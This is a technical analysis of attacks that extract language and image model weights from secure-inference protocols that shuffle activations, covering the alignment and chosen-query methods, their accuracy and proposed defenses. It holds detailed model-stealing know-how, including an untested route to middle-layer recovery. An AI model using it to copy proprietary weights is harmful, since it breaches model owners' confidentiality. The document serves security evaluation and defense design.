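Alignment only works if the inputs are nearly identical, but a linear system is easiest to solve when its inputs are very different. For example, with weights 2 and 3, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.001) give the outputs 5 and 5.003. If a small error turns the second output into 5.004, the client attributes the whole difference of 0.004 to the input change of 0.001 and concludes that the second weight is 4 and the first is 1. These weights fit both outputs the client saw, but for the input (1, −1) they give −3 instead of −1.

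The condition number, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest, measures this sensitivity. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. The condition number is about 4,000 for the two inputs above, which is why an error of 0.001 could change the weights by 1.

Li and colleagues don't report condition numbers for their layers, so the following estimate is not theirs. Suppose that n runs return the same vector, each time with independent errors of about one 18-bit unit per entry. Along the shared vector, the singular value is about √n times the vector's length. In the other directions only the errors contribute, and the singular values are about √n times 2^−18. The factor √n cancels. A vector of 512 entries of size 1 has length √512, or 22.6, so the condition number is about

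22.6 / 2^−18 ≈ 6 million.

This is just below the limit of 10^7 that Li and colleagues impose. The same estimate gives about 15 million for 3,072 entries at 18 bits and 370,000 for 512 entries at 14 bits.

Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a condition number of 6 million would leave about nine. Single precision keeps only about seven, so almost none would remain. The least-squares formula (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY squares the condition number, to about 3.5 × 10^13, which leaves two or three digits even in double precision. A client should therefore work with the singular values of X directly. Li and colleagues attribute much of the inaccuracy to machine rounding and suggest using higher precision in future, but they don't say which precision they used.

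Higher precision can't remove errors already in the data. The server also truncates the layer's output, which adds an error of about one unit to each entry. The inputs vary by only about one unit too, so in a single run the error is about as large as the effect the client is trying to measure. Averaging over N runs reduces the typical error per weight to about 1/√N, which is 0.0055 for the 32,768 queries on Pythia-70m and 0.0045 for the 49,152 on GPT-2. These are also rough estimates, and they don't depend on the number of fractional bits because the input variation and the output error scale together. If errors from earlier layers have built up, the inputs vary more and the recovered weights should be more accurate.

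This is a reason to make 16 times as many queries as the theoretical minimum, as Li and colleagues did. Deeper models don't need more queries, because each query yields a vector for every layer.

A client could also subtract the average run from every run. The differences satisfy the same linear equation without the bias, and the condition number falls because the large shared part is gone. The truncation errors in the outputs would remain.

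### Discarding the weakest directions

Li and colleagues limit the error by discarding every singular value smaller than the largest one divided by 10^7, so the solution has no component in the corresponding directions. In the small example, the client would keep only the direction (1, 1), in which both weights contribute equally, and estimate both as about 2.5. This estimate is wrong, but it is closer to the true values of 2 and 3 than the unstable answer of 1 and 4.

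Discarding too much loses real information about the weights, and discarding too little lets the errors back in. Li and colleagues tried five limits on one Pythia-70m layer with about 2,000 singular values:

| Limit on the condition number | Difference from the original weights |
|---|---|
| 10^5 | 0.0174 |
| 10^6 | 0.0171 |
| 10^7 | 0.0153 |
| 10^8 | 0.0161 |
| 10^9 | 0.0183 |

They used 10^7 throughout because it was the most accurate in most cases. They could only tell this by comparing the results with the original weights, which a real attacker doesn't have. But the worst choice increases the error by only about 20%, so an attacker wouldn't lose much by guessing.

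The result still changes between 10^8 and 10^9, so this layer must have some singular values more than 10^8 times smaller than the largest. The estimate from single-unit errors doesn't predict such small values. GELU may be the cause, since the number of singular values suggests that this is a second feed-forward layer, whose inputs are GELU outputs. GELU turns strongly negative numbers into values very close to zero, which hardly change between runs, so the client learns almost nothing about the weights attached to those neurons. Another prompt might activate them, but its activations would have their own unknown order.

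*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) describes truncating the singular values where they drop sharply, a rule that doesn't require access to the true weights. The rule is reliable when the noise is small, but larger noise can hide the drop, so the attacker can't tell how many directions carry real information.

Higher precision usually gave more accurate weights, but conditioning also explains why lower precision sometimes did better. At 14 bits the inputs are more varied than at 18 bits, and the condition number is roughly 16 times smaller. Alignment produces more mismatches at 14 bits, but in some layers the extra variety outweighed them. Reducing precision is therefore not a dependable defense within the tested range.

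### When the attention products stay hidden

To extract the query, key, value and output projections separately, the client must see the inputs and outputs of each one. PermLLM, by Zheng and colleagues, prevents this by keeping the products of activations secret-shared. The client sees the shuffled attention scores but never the queries, keys or values, so it can solve only for products of weight matrices.

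The value and output projections form one such product. Let X now contain the activations of the tokens so far, and let p be one head's softmax weightings. The head contributes

p(XW_v)W_o = (pX)(W_vW_o),

where W_o is the part of the output projection that belongs to this head. The client can compute pX if it knows both factors, and W_vW_o is then the unknown in an ordinary linear system. The client sees only the sum of all heads' contributions, so it has to solve for all their products together. This multiplies the number of input dimensions by the number of heads, giving 4,096 for Pythia-70m with 8 heads and 9,216 for GPT-2 with 12.

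Li and colleagues recovered these combined matrices with errors of about 0.001 to 0.004 for Pythia-70m. For GPT-2, the errors ranged from 0.03 in the first block to 0.14 in the last. They attribute GPT-2's larger errors to its having more heads. If they used the same queries as in their main experiment, GPT-2 also had only about five queries per input dimension, compared with eight for Pythia-70m.

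The derivation doesn't address how PermLLM's two-dimensional shuffle interferes with computing pX. The client has to know which weighting belongs to which token, and it needs the activations of different tokens in the same order. The shuffle prevents both. Repeating a prompt lets the client align each token with itself but not with other tokens. The experiment therefore supports the algebra but doesn't demonstrate an attack on PermLLM's attention module.

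The query and key projections are even harder to recover. Each attention score depends on the product W_qW_kᵀ and on the activations of two tokens. For GPT-2, this product has 768², or 589,824, unknown entries per head. Li and colleagues write the scores as a linear system in these entries but leave solving it to future work, because the system's size grows with the square of the model's width. A square matrix with 589,824 rows would take about 2.8 terabytes to store in double precision.

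Near-copies create another problem, which more memory wouldn't solve. With only one pair of tokens, the client can measure how the score responds when either activation changes slightly. To learn the whole product, it would also have to measure the combined effect of both changes, which is on the order of 2^−18 × 2^−18 = 2^−36, about 260,000 times smaller than the truncation errors. A prompt with at least 768 sufficiently different tokens could provide enough variation and would also split the problem into much smaller systems, but the client would again need those tokens' activations in a common order.

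Theoretical results suggest that the product is not especially hard to learn for an attacker who can choose the inputs. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, study an attacker who sends arbitrary vectors to a single attention head and sees one number for each query. With two-token inputs, the softmax becomes a simple curve that the attacker can invert, so each answer gives a linear equation in the entries of the product. About d² queries are enough for activations of length d.

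Extraction takes fewer queries when each attention head is narrow. The query and key vectors in GPT-2 have 64 entries, so the product of a head's query and key matrices has at most 64 independent rows. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a number of queries proportional to r × d is then enough, where r is the head's width. For GPT-2, r × d is 49,152, compared with 589,824 otherwise, before a constant factor.

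Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, extend the analysis to several heads whose outputs the attacker sees only as a sum. They separate the heads' contributions by varying the number of copies of a token in the input. For H heads they need 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about 28 million at GPT-2's size. As with the split GPT-2, the outputs determine only the products of the query and key matrices.

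Neither algorithm works directly for a semi-honest client, because it can't choose its activations. But that client sees the scores, so it doesn't have to infer them from the head's output. It is still unknown whether it can get enough variety while keeping the activations alignable. Until it can, a client facing hidden attention products can't compute attention scores in its own copy, so its model is incomplete.

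### How accurate the extracted weights were

Li and colleagues compared each extracted weight with its counterpart in the original model, for the case where the client sees the input and output of every linear layer. They call their measure an L1-norm difference, which normally means a sum of absolute differences, but here it is presumably an average per weight. If it were a sum over a million weights, a value of 0.01 would mean errors of about 10^−8 each, far too small to explain how much worse the copies performed. The table gives the lowest and highest values across each model's blocks, as printed on their charts.

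| Weights | Pythia-70m, 6 blocks | GPT-2, 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | 0.0026–0.0253 | 0.003–0.019 |
| Output projection | 0.0003–0.0010 | 0.001–0.007 |
| First feed-forward layer | 0.0011–0.0026 | 0.007–0.034 |
| Second feed-forward layer | 0.0089–0.0169 | 0.021–0.077 |

Most of these values are within, or not far above, the range of 10^−4 to 10^−2 that the paper gives as its main result. GPT-2's second feed-forward layer is the clearest exception, with an error above 0.02 in every block. Li and colleagues say that the errors are consistently lower for Pythia-70m than for GPT-2. That is true of three rows in the table, but Pythia-70m has the largest single error for the query, key and value projections.

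Truncation errors alone are estimated to give a value of about 0.005, and many of the values are within a few times that. The results are worse for the second feed-forward layers, which fits the suggestion that little can be learned about the weights of nearly inactive neurons.

Whether an error of 0.01 is small depends on the size of the weights, which Li and colleagues don't report. As a rough guide, a layer with 768 inputs of size 1 produces outputs of about the same size if its weights are around 1/√768, or 0.036. Trained weights can be several times larger, so an error of 0.01 could be anything from a few percent of a typical weight to more than a quarter of it. Errors also add up across a layer. If the inputs are of size 1 and each of the 768 weights behind an output has an independent error of 0.01, the output is off by about 0.28.

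### How well the copies worked

Perplexity is a better test of the copies, since it measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Li and colleagues tested the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Version | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
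| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Extracted copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Copy after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Without further training, the copies have 40% higher perplexity than the original for Pythia-70m and more than double for GPT-2. Still, a model with badly wrong weights would do far worse, so the attack has recovered much of what the originals learned, apart from whatever the embeddings contributed.

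These results must come from the setting where the client sees the queries and keys, because the attack doesn't recover the query-key product when they are hidden. The results apply to a protocol that reveals more than PermLLM does.

Fine-tuning, a short period of additional training, took at most six minutes and brought both copies close to the originals. The Pythia-70m copy's perplexity ended up 2% higher than the original's, and the GPT-2 copy's ended up 0.2% higher. Li and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned copy can effectively replace the original.

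That conclusion needs a control experiment. The paper doesn't name the fine-tuning data. If it came from WikiText or similar text, training would have improved the copy's score partly by adapting the copy to the test, and would probably have improved the original's score too. The fair comparison would then be with a fine-tuned original. It would also help to test a model with random weights, and one with only the correct embeddings, after the same training. The paper doesn't name the hardware either, and six minutes on a large cluster is much more training than on one graphics card.

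Two models can have similar perplexity and still give different answers to many individual prompts. Measuring how often the copy and the original choose the same next token would be a more direct test of whether they behave alike. The experiment is good evidence that the extracted weights are a useful starting point for training a substitute, but weaker evidence that the fine-tuned copy reproduces the original model.

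Both targets are also very small by current standards. Li and colleagues say the accuracy of the extracted weights tends to fall as models grow. The untuned copies fit this pattern, with the copy of GPT-2 losing far more than the copy of Pythia-70m. Li and colleagues argue that success on small models is enough to show the weakness of shuffling.

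## Extraction by chosen queries in hybrid homomorphic inference

The alignment attack needs repeated prompts because a semi-honest client can't choose the activations that reach a layer. A SAFHIRE client can choose them, so it doesn't need to repeat prompts. It can send the same zero and unit vectors that would extract the weights of an unshuffled layer, but it receives the outputs in shuffled order. How much of the model this reveals depends mainly on how often the order changes.

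### What the client sends and receives

Biswas and colleagues write a linear layer as Ax + b, where x is the input vector. Each column of A holds the weights applied to one entry of x, and each row holds the weights of one output neuron. In every round, the server puts the incoming entries back in their true order, computes Ax + b on ciphertexts, and returns the results in a new secret order.

The first and last layers get less protection because the client supplies the first layer's inputs in their true order, and the server leaves the last layer's outputs unshuffled so that the client can read the answer.

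The server derives each order from a secret seed that depends on the session identifier and the round number. The client starts a new session for every inference, and the server rejects messages with an old round number. A client can therefore query each layer only once per session, and the next session uses new orders.

SAFHIRE's client always gets exact values despite the encryption noise. The values lie on a grid of equally spaced steps, and the noise has to stay below half a step for decryption to work.

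### Three queries that match weights with biases

Biswas and colleagues describe an attack on their own first layer, where the server shuffles only the outputs. Suppose the layer has two neurons with biases (1, 5), and the weights attached to one input are (2, 1). Let e be the vector with a 1 at that input and zeros elsewhere. The client sends three queries, in separate sessions:

| Query | True output | Values the client sees, in unknown order |
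|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 5) | 1, 5 |
| e | (3, 6) | 3, 6 |
| 2e | (5, 7) | 5, 7 |

From the first two answers alone, the bias 1 could have grown to 3 or 6, which would make the weight 2 or 5. The third answer removes the ambiguity, because each neuron's value in the second answer must lie halfway between its values in the first and third. The midpoint of 1 and 5 is 3, which is in the second answer, but the midpoint of 1 and 7 is 4, which is not. The neuron with bias 1 therefore has weight (5 − 1)/2 = 2. For the neuron with bias 5, the only midpoint that fits is 6, so its weight is 1. If several pairings fit, another query such as 3e can distinguish them.

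The client repeats this for every input. If all the biases differ, the client can tell which weights belong to the same neuron, because they appear with the same bias in every column. With 2d + 1 queries for d inputs, the client gets the whole matrix with its rows in an unknown order.

Biswas and colleagues acknowledge this leak but consider the model safe, because an attacker has a 1 in 512! chance of guessing the order of 512 rows. However, a working copy doesn't need the original order, so their attack already extracts functionally equivalent weights for the first layer.

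The last layer is just as exposed. Its outputs arrive in their true order, so each query with a single 1 returns a complete column plus the bias, and only the order of the columns is unknown.

### The argument that only a histogram leaks

In the layers between, the server also reorders the inputs. A 1 in a given position therefore reaches an unknown column, probably a different one in the next session. The queries e and 2e no longer probe the same column, so the midpoint test fails. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the client sees only unordered mixtures of columns and can learn at most a histogram of the values in the whole matrix A.

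This conclusion is wrong, because a vector with a single 1 still has a single 1 after any reordering. The server therefore returns one column plus the bias, not a mixture of columns. The client doesn't know which column it is, but it knows that these values come from the same column.

Kim and Lee turned this into an attack, which they presented at ESORICS 2026, a computer security conference. The client sends vectors with a single 1, rounds each answer to the grid and sorts it. For column Aⱼ it gets

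sⱼ = sort(Aⱼ + b).

The recovered summary is the collection {s₁, …, s_d}, with duplicates kept but columns unlabeled. A query of zeros also reveals sort(b). For the first layer, the client knows which column each element belongs to. Kim and Lee call the summary permutation-invariant because reordering the layer's inputs or outputs doesn't change it.

Three small matrices without biases show how much the summary reveals:

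| Matrix | First row | Second row | Histogram | Sorted columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 1 | 0, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | (0, 2) and (1, 3) |
| Q | 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | (0, 1) and (2, 3) |
| R | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | (0, 2) and (1, 3) |

P, Q and R all have the same histogram, and only Q has a different summary. P and R share a summary but compute different functions. For the input (1, 1), P returns (3, 3) and R returns (5, 1). The summary doesn't show which entries of different columns belong to the same neuron, which is needed to make a working copy. For a layer with 16 neurons and 27 inputs, up to (16!)^26 (about 2^1150) different matrices fit the same summary, even if the order of the neurons is ignored.

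With biases, the summary doesn't fully determine the weights in a column either. In the three-query example, it contains (1, 5) and (3, 6), which fit both the weights (2, 1) and the weights (5, −2).

### How many queries it takes

Kim and Lee prove that d + 1 queries are enough to recover the summary and that no attack can do it with fewer. With fewer than d queries, some combination of inputs remains untested, and the weights could differ there without changing any answer.

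For the middle layers, this count assumes that the client can send all its queries in one session, while the orders stay fixed. If it could, all the answers would be in the same order, and the client could subtract the answer to the zero query from the others to get A itself, up to the order of its rows and columns, instead of only a sorted summary. SAFHIRE's security therefore depends on allowing only one query per layer in each session. The server also has to refuse repeated session identifiers, because the client chooses them.

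When the orders change with every query, each query returns a random column, and the client has to keep querying until it has seen every column. Kim and Lee show that d(ln d + c) queries are enough with probability at least 1 − e^−c. For the widest layers of ResNet-20, with d = 576 and c = 3, this is about 5,400 queries. Their simulations needed between 58% and 87% of the predicted number.

One session can include a query to every layer, so roughly 5,400 sessions could cover the whole network. At 25.7 seconds each, the fastest time Biswas and colleagues report for ResNet-20, the sessions would take about 39 hours.

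### What the experiments tested

Kim and Lee recovered the summaries of all 21 convolutional layers of a ResNet-20 with no errors, using 5,712 queries. They ran the attack on encrypted data, once with fixed orders and once with a new order for every query. Both runs used the same number of queries, which suggests that the second redrew only the output order, because redrawing the input order too would have required more.

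They describe Concrete, the encryption library they used, as the one underlying SAFHIRE. However, Biswas and colleagues implemented SAFHIRE themselves in Julia and used Concrete-ML only for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the attack works on real ciphertexts of the same general type, but it was not run against SAFHIRE itself.

Kim and Lee also treat each convolution as a small matrix. The first layer becomes a 16 × 27 matrix, with one row for each of the 16 filters and one column for each of a filter's 3 × 3 weights in three color channels. In Biswas and colleagues' protocol, the client sends a whole image and the server shuffles all 16,384 outputs together. A single bright pixel away from the edge changes nine outputs per filter, so the client would see nine of the matrix's columns mixed.

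For the first layer, this doesn't add any queries. The client can place the pixel in the middle, on each edge and in each corner, where part of the filter falls outside the image, and work out the nine columns from the differences. Nine placements for each of three colors, plus the zero query, again make 28 queries. In later layers the client can't choose the pixel's position, and it would probably need more queries than Kim and Lee's count.

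Kim and Lee tested larger models without encryption, by simulating the answers of individual layers. They exactly recovered all 600 convolutional layers of eight ImageNet networks, the largest with 58 million parameters, and 37 linear layers of ViT-B/16, an image transformer. They say these 37 include the query, key and value projections, but the model has 12 blocks and therefore at least 48 matrices of the kinds they list. Three matrices per block plus the final classifier would make 37. Leaving out some layers matters little, because the proof covers any linear layer whose answers the client can round correctly.

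They also say that the recovery applies unchanged to the language model that PermLLM targets, but later exclude PermLLM because it shuffles along the token sequence. That reason is incomplete, since PermLLM also shuffles the entries that go into GELU. A clearer obstacle is that PermLLM assumes a semi-honest client, which can't submit these queries.

### What an attacker can do with the summary

The summary identifies a model reliably. Kim and Lee trained 20 copies of ResNet-20 that differed only in their random starting point, and computed the length of each column in the first layer. The sorted list of lengths differed between the copies in all 190 pairs. A client could use such a list to find out which of several known models a service is running.

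Fingerprints also reveal which model another was fine-tuned from, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Kim and Lee fine-tuned five of the networks in three ways each and matched all 15 resulting models to the right parent. The smallest distance between unrelated parents was 26.7 times the largest distance between parent and child after mild fine-tuning, but only 1.59 times after aggressive fine-tuning, so more extensive retraining might hide a model's origin.

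The evidence that the summary helps to copy a model is much weaker. Kim and Lee trained a new network to imitate the original's outputs on 5,000 images, and it reached 71.6% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the original. Encouraging its columns to match the recovered lengths raised its accuracy to 74.7%. But using column lengths from an unrelated network of the same design raised it to 74.0%, and the 0.7-point difference is well within the variation between runs. Most of the gain came from knowing the typical column lengths of a trained ResNet-20, which an attacker could learn by training one.

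Kim and Lee consider confidentiality broken if an attacker can tell which of two candidate models the server is running. Their attack always succeeds at this when the summaries differ. A cryptographic guarantee would have to rule this out, but telling two models apart is far easier than building a working copy of one.

### Could the client recover the middle layers too?

A chosen-query client may be able to learn more than the summary describes. Input shuffling protects the middle layers because the client can't target the same column twice. However, the client sees the previous layer's outputs in the same secret order it must use for its next input, and it can choose those outputs so that they reveal the order.

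Suppose the previous layer has biases 4, 7 and 9. The client sends it a vector of zeros and receives the biases in shuffled order, for example (9, 4, 7). The neuron with bias 7 is in third place, so the client sends (0, 0, 1) to the next layer. In another session it might receive (7, 9, 4) and send (2, 0, 0). Both queries reach the same column. The client can then apply the three-query method of Biswas and colleagues, which would recover the middle layer up to the order of its rows and columns, and that is enough for a working copy.

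This combination is untested, and it requires the biases to differ. At 8-bit precision there are only 256 possible values, so in a layer with 3,072 neurons, many must share a bias. In a convolution, all positions in a channel share one bias, so the client could choose the channel but not the pixel. A different fixed input to the previous layer might separate more neurons. The method still undermines the claim that a client can't target a column without knowing the secret order.

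### Why the privacy theorem doesn't protect the weights

Biswas and colleagues also support shuffling with a theorem from differential privacy, which limits how much a random result can reveal about its input. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighboring inputs x and x′ and any set S of results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the two inputs produce nearly the same distribution of results. Local privacy means that each entry satisfies this condition separately, with parameters ε₀ and δ₀. Shuffling many entries strengthens the guarantee, because an observer can't tell where each entry came from.

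In SAFHIRE, encryption noise is supposed to provide the local privacy. If it does, the theorem bounds the privacy parameter for n shuffled entries by

ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n)).

For the 16,384 outputs of ResNet-20's first layer, with ε₀ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε falls to about 0.17. This would be a strong guarantee if the noise met the condition.

Kim and Lee prove that it can't. With a step of 1, a true value of 3 produces results between 2.5 and 3.5, and a true value of 4 produces results between 3.5 and 4.5. The ranges don't overlap, so a result of 3.2 can only come from 3. Let S be the range around 3. A result falls in S with probability 1 when the true value is 3 and probability 0 when it is 4, so the condition becomes 1 ≤ e^ε₀ · 0 + δ₀. Therefore δ₀ must be at least 1, and a guarantee with δ₀ = 1 permits any leak. The theorem then multiplies δ₀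 by more than 2n, so shuffling can't repair the guarantee.

A true bell curve has tails that extend past half a step, so the ranges overlap slightly. But a result in those tails is a decryption error, and typical encryption settings keep the probability of such an error below 2^−128. Noise that allows correct decryption therefore provides practically no local privacy.

The theorem also does not show that the weights stay confidential, which would require comparing two models on the same input. It compares two inputs to the same model, so a server that ignored its input and always returned its weights would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

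### The revision of October 2026

Kim and Lee posted their paper in July 2026. Biswas and colleagues revised theirs on October 19 without citing it. The revision weakens its claim about differential privacy, stating that the theorem holds only if the outputs are already locally private and that a guarantee for the weights would need further analysis. It still presents the bell-shaped noise as empirical support for that condition, but the condition fails because the noise stays within half a step, as the revision itself reports.

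Biswas and colleagues now distinguish two modes. In exact inference, confidentiality depends on shuffling alone. In noisy inference, the server adds enough noise for the theorem to apply. This reduces accuracy, an issue they leave for future work. Kim and Lee had already tested added noise on ResNet-20. With noise at 100 times the half-step limit, they could still identify all 20 models. At 1,000 times the limit, identification failed, but accuracy dropped from 82% to 59%.

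The revision doesn't answer the extraction attack. It repeats the claim that input shuffling leaves only a histogram, which Kim and Lee's result contradicts, and its abstract still calls reconstruction of the model "practically impossible". Kim and Lee don't disprove the abstract's claim for the middle layers, because their summary isn't a working copy. For the first and last layers, the paper's own analysis shows how to recover working weights.

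## Defenses and what each costs in communication and accuracy

The alignment attack needs repeated activations that are close but not identical, access to the activations on both sides of a linear layer, and tens of thousands of queries. A defense can try to deny the attacker any of these. Li and colleagues suggest two defenses in a short appendix, adding noise and computing LayerNorm privately, but test neither.

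### Noise that mixes up the entries

The server can add random noise to each activation before the client sees it. It can't remove the noise e later, because GELU(x + e) differs from GELU(x) by an amount that depends on the hidden x. The noise therefore affects the model's answer. Li and colleagues expect this to limit how much noise a server can add, so they call noise a partial defense.

To stop alignment, the noise has to be about as large as the gaps between neighboring values in the sorted vector. For 2,048 entries with a standard deviation of 1, the gaps near the middle average about 0.0012. The coarsest precision that Li and colleagues tested has a unit of 0.00006, and the client still matched over 97% of entries. Noise of about 0.001, or 16 times that unit, would mix up many of the neighbors near the middle. It would be only a thousandth of a typical entry, so it might have little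 effect on a transformer's accuracy. Li and colleagues don't measure this effect, so its size is unknown.

The noise would also help the attacker by making the inputs to the next linear layer vary more between repetitions. Too little variation was a major source of error in the extracted weights. The client would know these inputs exactly, apart from their order, because it applies GELU to the noisy values and returns the results. Entries far from all the others would still be easy to match.

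Adding enough noise to stop Kim and Lee's attack badly reduced ResNet-20's accuracy, and deeper networks tolerate even less noise because it builds up from layer to layer. ResNet-20 lost no accuracy at 100 times the half-step limit, but ResNet-50, with 53 convolutional layers, became unusable somewhere between 30 and 70 times the limit. Less noise would probably be enough to stop alignment. Kim and Lee identify models by the lengths of weight columns, and each length combines many entries, so it stays recognizable under noise that would scramble the order of those entries.

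A client can also average the noise away, as it can with BAYHENN's random weights. When Kim and Lee repeated each query five times at 1,000 times the limit, the mean error fell from 0.92 to 0.38. Averaging is straightforward if the order stays fixed, but if it changes, the client has to sort each answer first, which adds another error. Suppose two entries are both 5 and the noise on each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sorted answer is equally likely to be each of (4, 4), (4, 6), (4, 6) and (6, 6), so the average approaches (4.5, 5.5) instead of (5, 5), however many times the client repeats the query. Changing the order between queries and adding noise therefore protect better together than either does alone, though how much better is an open question.

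### Truncation without the random error

With exact truncation, repeating a prompt would give the client no new equations. This defense doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but it requires more communication.

The extra communication goes into detecting the full turn of the clock and the lost carry, which neither party can see alone. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Secure Two-Party Protocols for a Class of Functions* (2025) gives the traffic of one exact truncation as

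λ(k + 1) + ℓ + 13k + C bits,

where λ is the security parameter, k is the number of dropped bits, ℓ is the length of a share and C is the cost of detecting the full turn. With λ = 128, k = 18 and ℓ = 64, this comes to 2,730 bits, or 341 bytes, plus C. Truncating locally sends nothing.

For GPT-2's roughly 83,000 truncated values per token, exact truncation would add at least 28 MB. A transformer layer of width 4,096, the size in the PermLLM benchmark, has about 37,000 such values if its feed-forward network widens the vector fourfold. Exact truncation would add at least 12.6 MB to the 0.49 MB the layer now sends. At 1 Gbps, the added transfer would take 0.1 seconds and nearly double PermLLM's time for the layer. At 100 Mbps, it would take 1 second, about four times as long as the layer takes now. The result would still be much faster than Puma, which took 11 to 14 seconds. These are minimum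 estimates for a fixed-point version of PermLLM, and they leave out C, extra rounds and computation.

Designers have had little reason to accept the extra communication that exact truncation requires, because a random truncation error does no harm in a protocol that keeps all activations hidden. *High-Throughput Secure Multiparty Computation with an Honest Majority in Various Network Settings* (2022) builds truncation with a random error into multiplication among three or four parties without extra communication. *VeilTune* (2026), a system for secure fine-tuning, keeps local truncation because exact protocols add communication to every product. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) also truncates locally.

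Exact truncation eliminates run-to-run variation only if truncation is the only source of randomness. Floating-point masks introduce rounding errors that change from run to run. CKKS, a common homomorphic encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic, also introduces errors that vary between runs. Biswas and colleagues note that its encryption noise and rescaling disturb intermediate values.

The client might also get small variations without any randomness by changing one early token in a long prompt and looking at the last token's activation. Attention averages the value vectors of all the tokens so far. If a 1,000-token prompt weighted every token equally, replacing one would move that average by about a thousandth of the difference between the old and new value vectors. A shift of 0.001 is about the size of the gaps, which is too large for reliable alignment. But attention is usually uneven,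 and replacing a token with a weight of 0.00001 would cause a shift of only about 0.00001, or less than three 18-bit units. The client can look for such tokens by trying replacements and checking how far the sorted activations move.

GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and room for 1,024 in a prompt, so an attacker would have some 50 million single-token changes to try. The resulting variations could also be slightly larger than truncation errors, which would make the weights easier to solve for. The method would not work on one layer, the first block's query, key and value projections, because its inputs don't depend on earlier tokens. This variant is untested, but it suggests that exact truncation would stop the published attack without making shuffled activations safe.

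### Computing LayerNorm privately

Li and colleagues also propose computing LayerNorm under encryption while still showing the client the inputs to softmax and GELU. LayerNorm comes just before the query, key and value projections and the first feed-forward layer, so the client would no longer see the inputs to those layers. It would also no longer see the outputs of the output projection and the second feed-forward layer, which go into the residual connection and then into LayerNorm. The client would therefore be missing either the input or the output of every linear layer in a block, and Li and colleagues conclude that this makes recovering the weights impossible.

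The client could still learn something about several layers combined. Let g be GELU's output in one block and z the input to GELU in the next. In a simplified model with no attention module in between, the server computes

z = (h + gV)CW/s,

where V is the second feed-forward layer of one block, W is the first feed-forward layer of the next, and h is the vector that the residual connection adds. C is a fixed matrix that subtracts the mean, and s is the standard deviation. LayerNorm's trained weights are part of W, and the formula leaves out biases. Multiplying both sides by s gives

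sz = hCW + g(VCW).

The client sees z and g. When it repeats a prompt, h and s barely change, so hCW acts like a bias and VCW like the weight matrix of a single linear layer. LayerNorm divides each token's result by a single number, s, which the client can't see, but this preserves the ratios between entries. For example, if the unscaled result is (2, 6) and s is 2, the client sees (1, 3). The client could therefore try to estimate VCW with least squares after alignment, although hidden changes in h and s would add errors.

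Li and colleagues are right that this route doesn't reveal V and W separately, since it gives only their product. But a working copy doesn't always need the separate matrices, as with the query and key projections. It would need the right value of s for new prompts and a way to reproduce h, and repeating one prompt gives neither. In a model such as GPT-2, an attention module and a second LayerNorm also come between the two GELUs, so the client would learn only how small changes travel through them for that prompt. Private LayerNorm would make extraction much harder, but the argument in the appendix doesn't prove it impossible.

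The overhead is also uncertain. Li and colleagues say LayerNorm is much faster than softmax or GELU because its hardest step, the reciprocal square root, runs only once per vector, but they give no timings. Ritual's *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models* cites measurements in which softmax needed about 15 times as much traffic as matrix multiplication and GELU about four times as much, but it gives no figure for LayerNorm.

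Processing one number per vector saves traffic and computation, but it doesn't reduce the number of sequential messages needed to compute a square root. If a private LayerNorm takes 20 round trips of 10 milliseconds each, it takes 0.2 seconds. ChatGLM-6B has 28 layers with two LayerNorms each, so this would add about 11 seconds per token to PermLLM's current 3. Li and colleagues expect only a slight increase in latency, which is plausible for two machines in the same building but less so over a slow connection.

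There may be a way to hide LayerNorm's inputs with less overhead, though this idea is also untested. GELU acts on each entry separately, so the server can reorder the entries but can't mix them. LayerNorm uses only the vector's mean and length, so the server could apply a random rotation that preserves both, then reverse it. The rotation mixes all the entries, leaving no individual values to match. With a new rotation for every vector, the client would learn little beyond the mean and length. PermLLM's helper could correct for a secret rotation as it does for a secret order. LayerNorm's trained weights would have to be applied afterwards, and the server would need to prepare many rotations.

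### Counting queries and looking for repeats

As with unshuffled activations, a limit that reliably prevents a full solution for GPT-2's first feed-forward layer must be below 769 in total for all clients who might cooperate. Shuffling doesn't prevent cooperation, because clients that agree on a prompt can pool their activations and match them by value across accounts. Shuffling does make the limit less strict, because it counts queries instead of tokens, but someone who asks 50 questions a day would still reach it in about two weeks.

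The low speed of secure inference also limits the attack. Li and colleagues base their one-dollar estimate on the price of ordinary commercial services and on answers as short as "yes" or "no". For a model whose largest layer dimension is 16,384, their rule of 16 queries per dimension gives 262,144 queries. At PermLLM's 3 seconds per token, running these in sequence would take about nine days, though an attacker could run several sessions in parallel.

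Detecting repeated prompts is harder than counting requests. The server can usually see the size and number of messages, so it might notice thousands of requests of the same length. But the attack uses activations from only one generation step, so the client can vary the response length. The two parties could also check for repeats under encryption and reveal only whether a prompt had appeared before. That would tell the server something about its clients' prompts, and a client could avoid detection by changing a token that hardly affects the activation.

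Kim and Lee mention another check, in which the client supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its input is well formed without revealing anything else about it. A proof that each layer's input came from the previous layer would rule out the artificial inputs in their attack on SAFHIRE. It wouldn't affect the alignment attack, because the client in that attack repeats a real prompt and its inputs would pass the check.

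### Reusing secrets makes extraction easier

Reusing one order would let the client skip the alignment step and send a wide variety of prompts. That variety would also remove most of the numerical problems.

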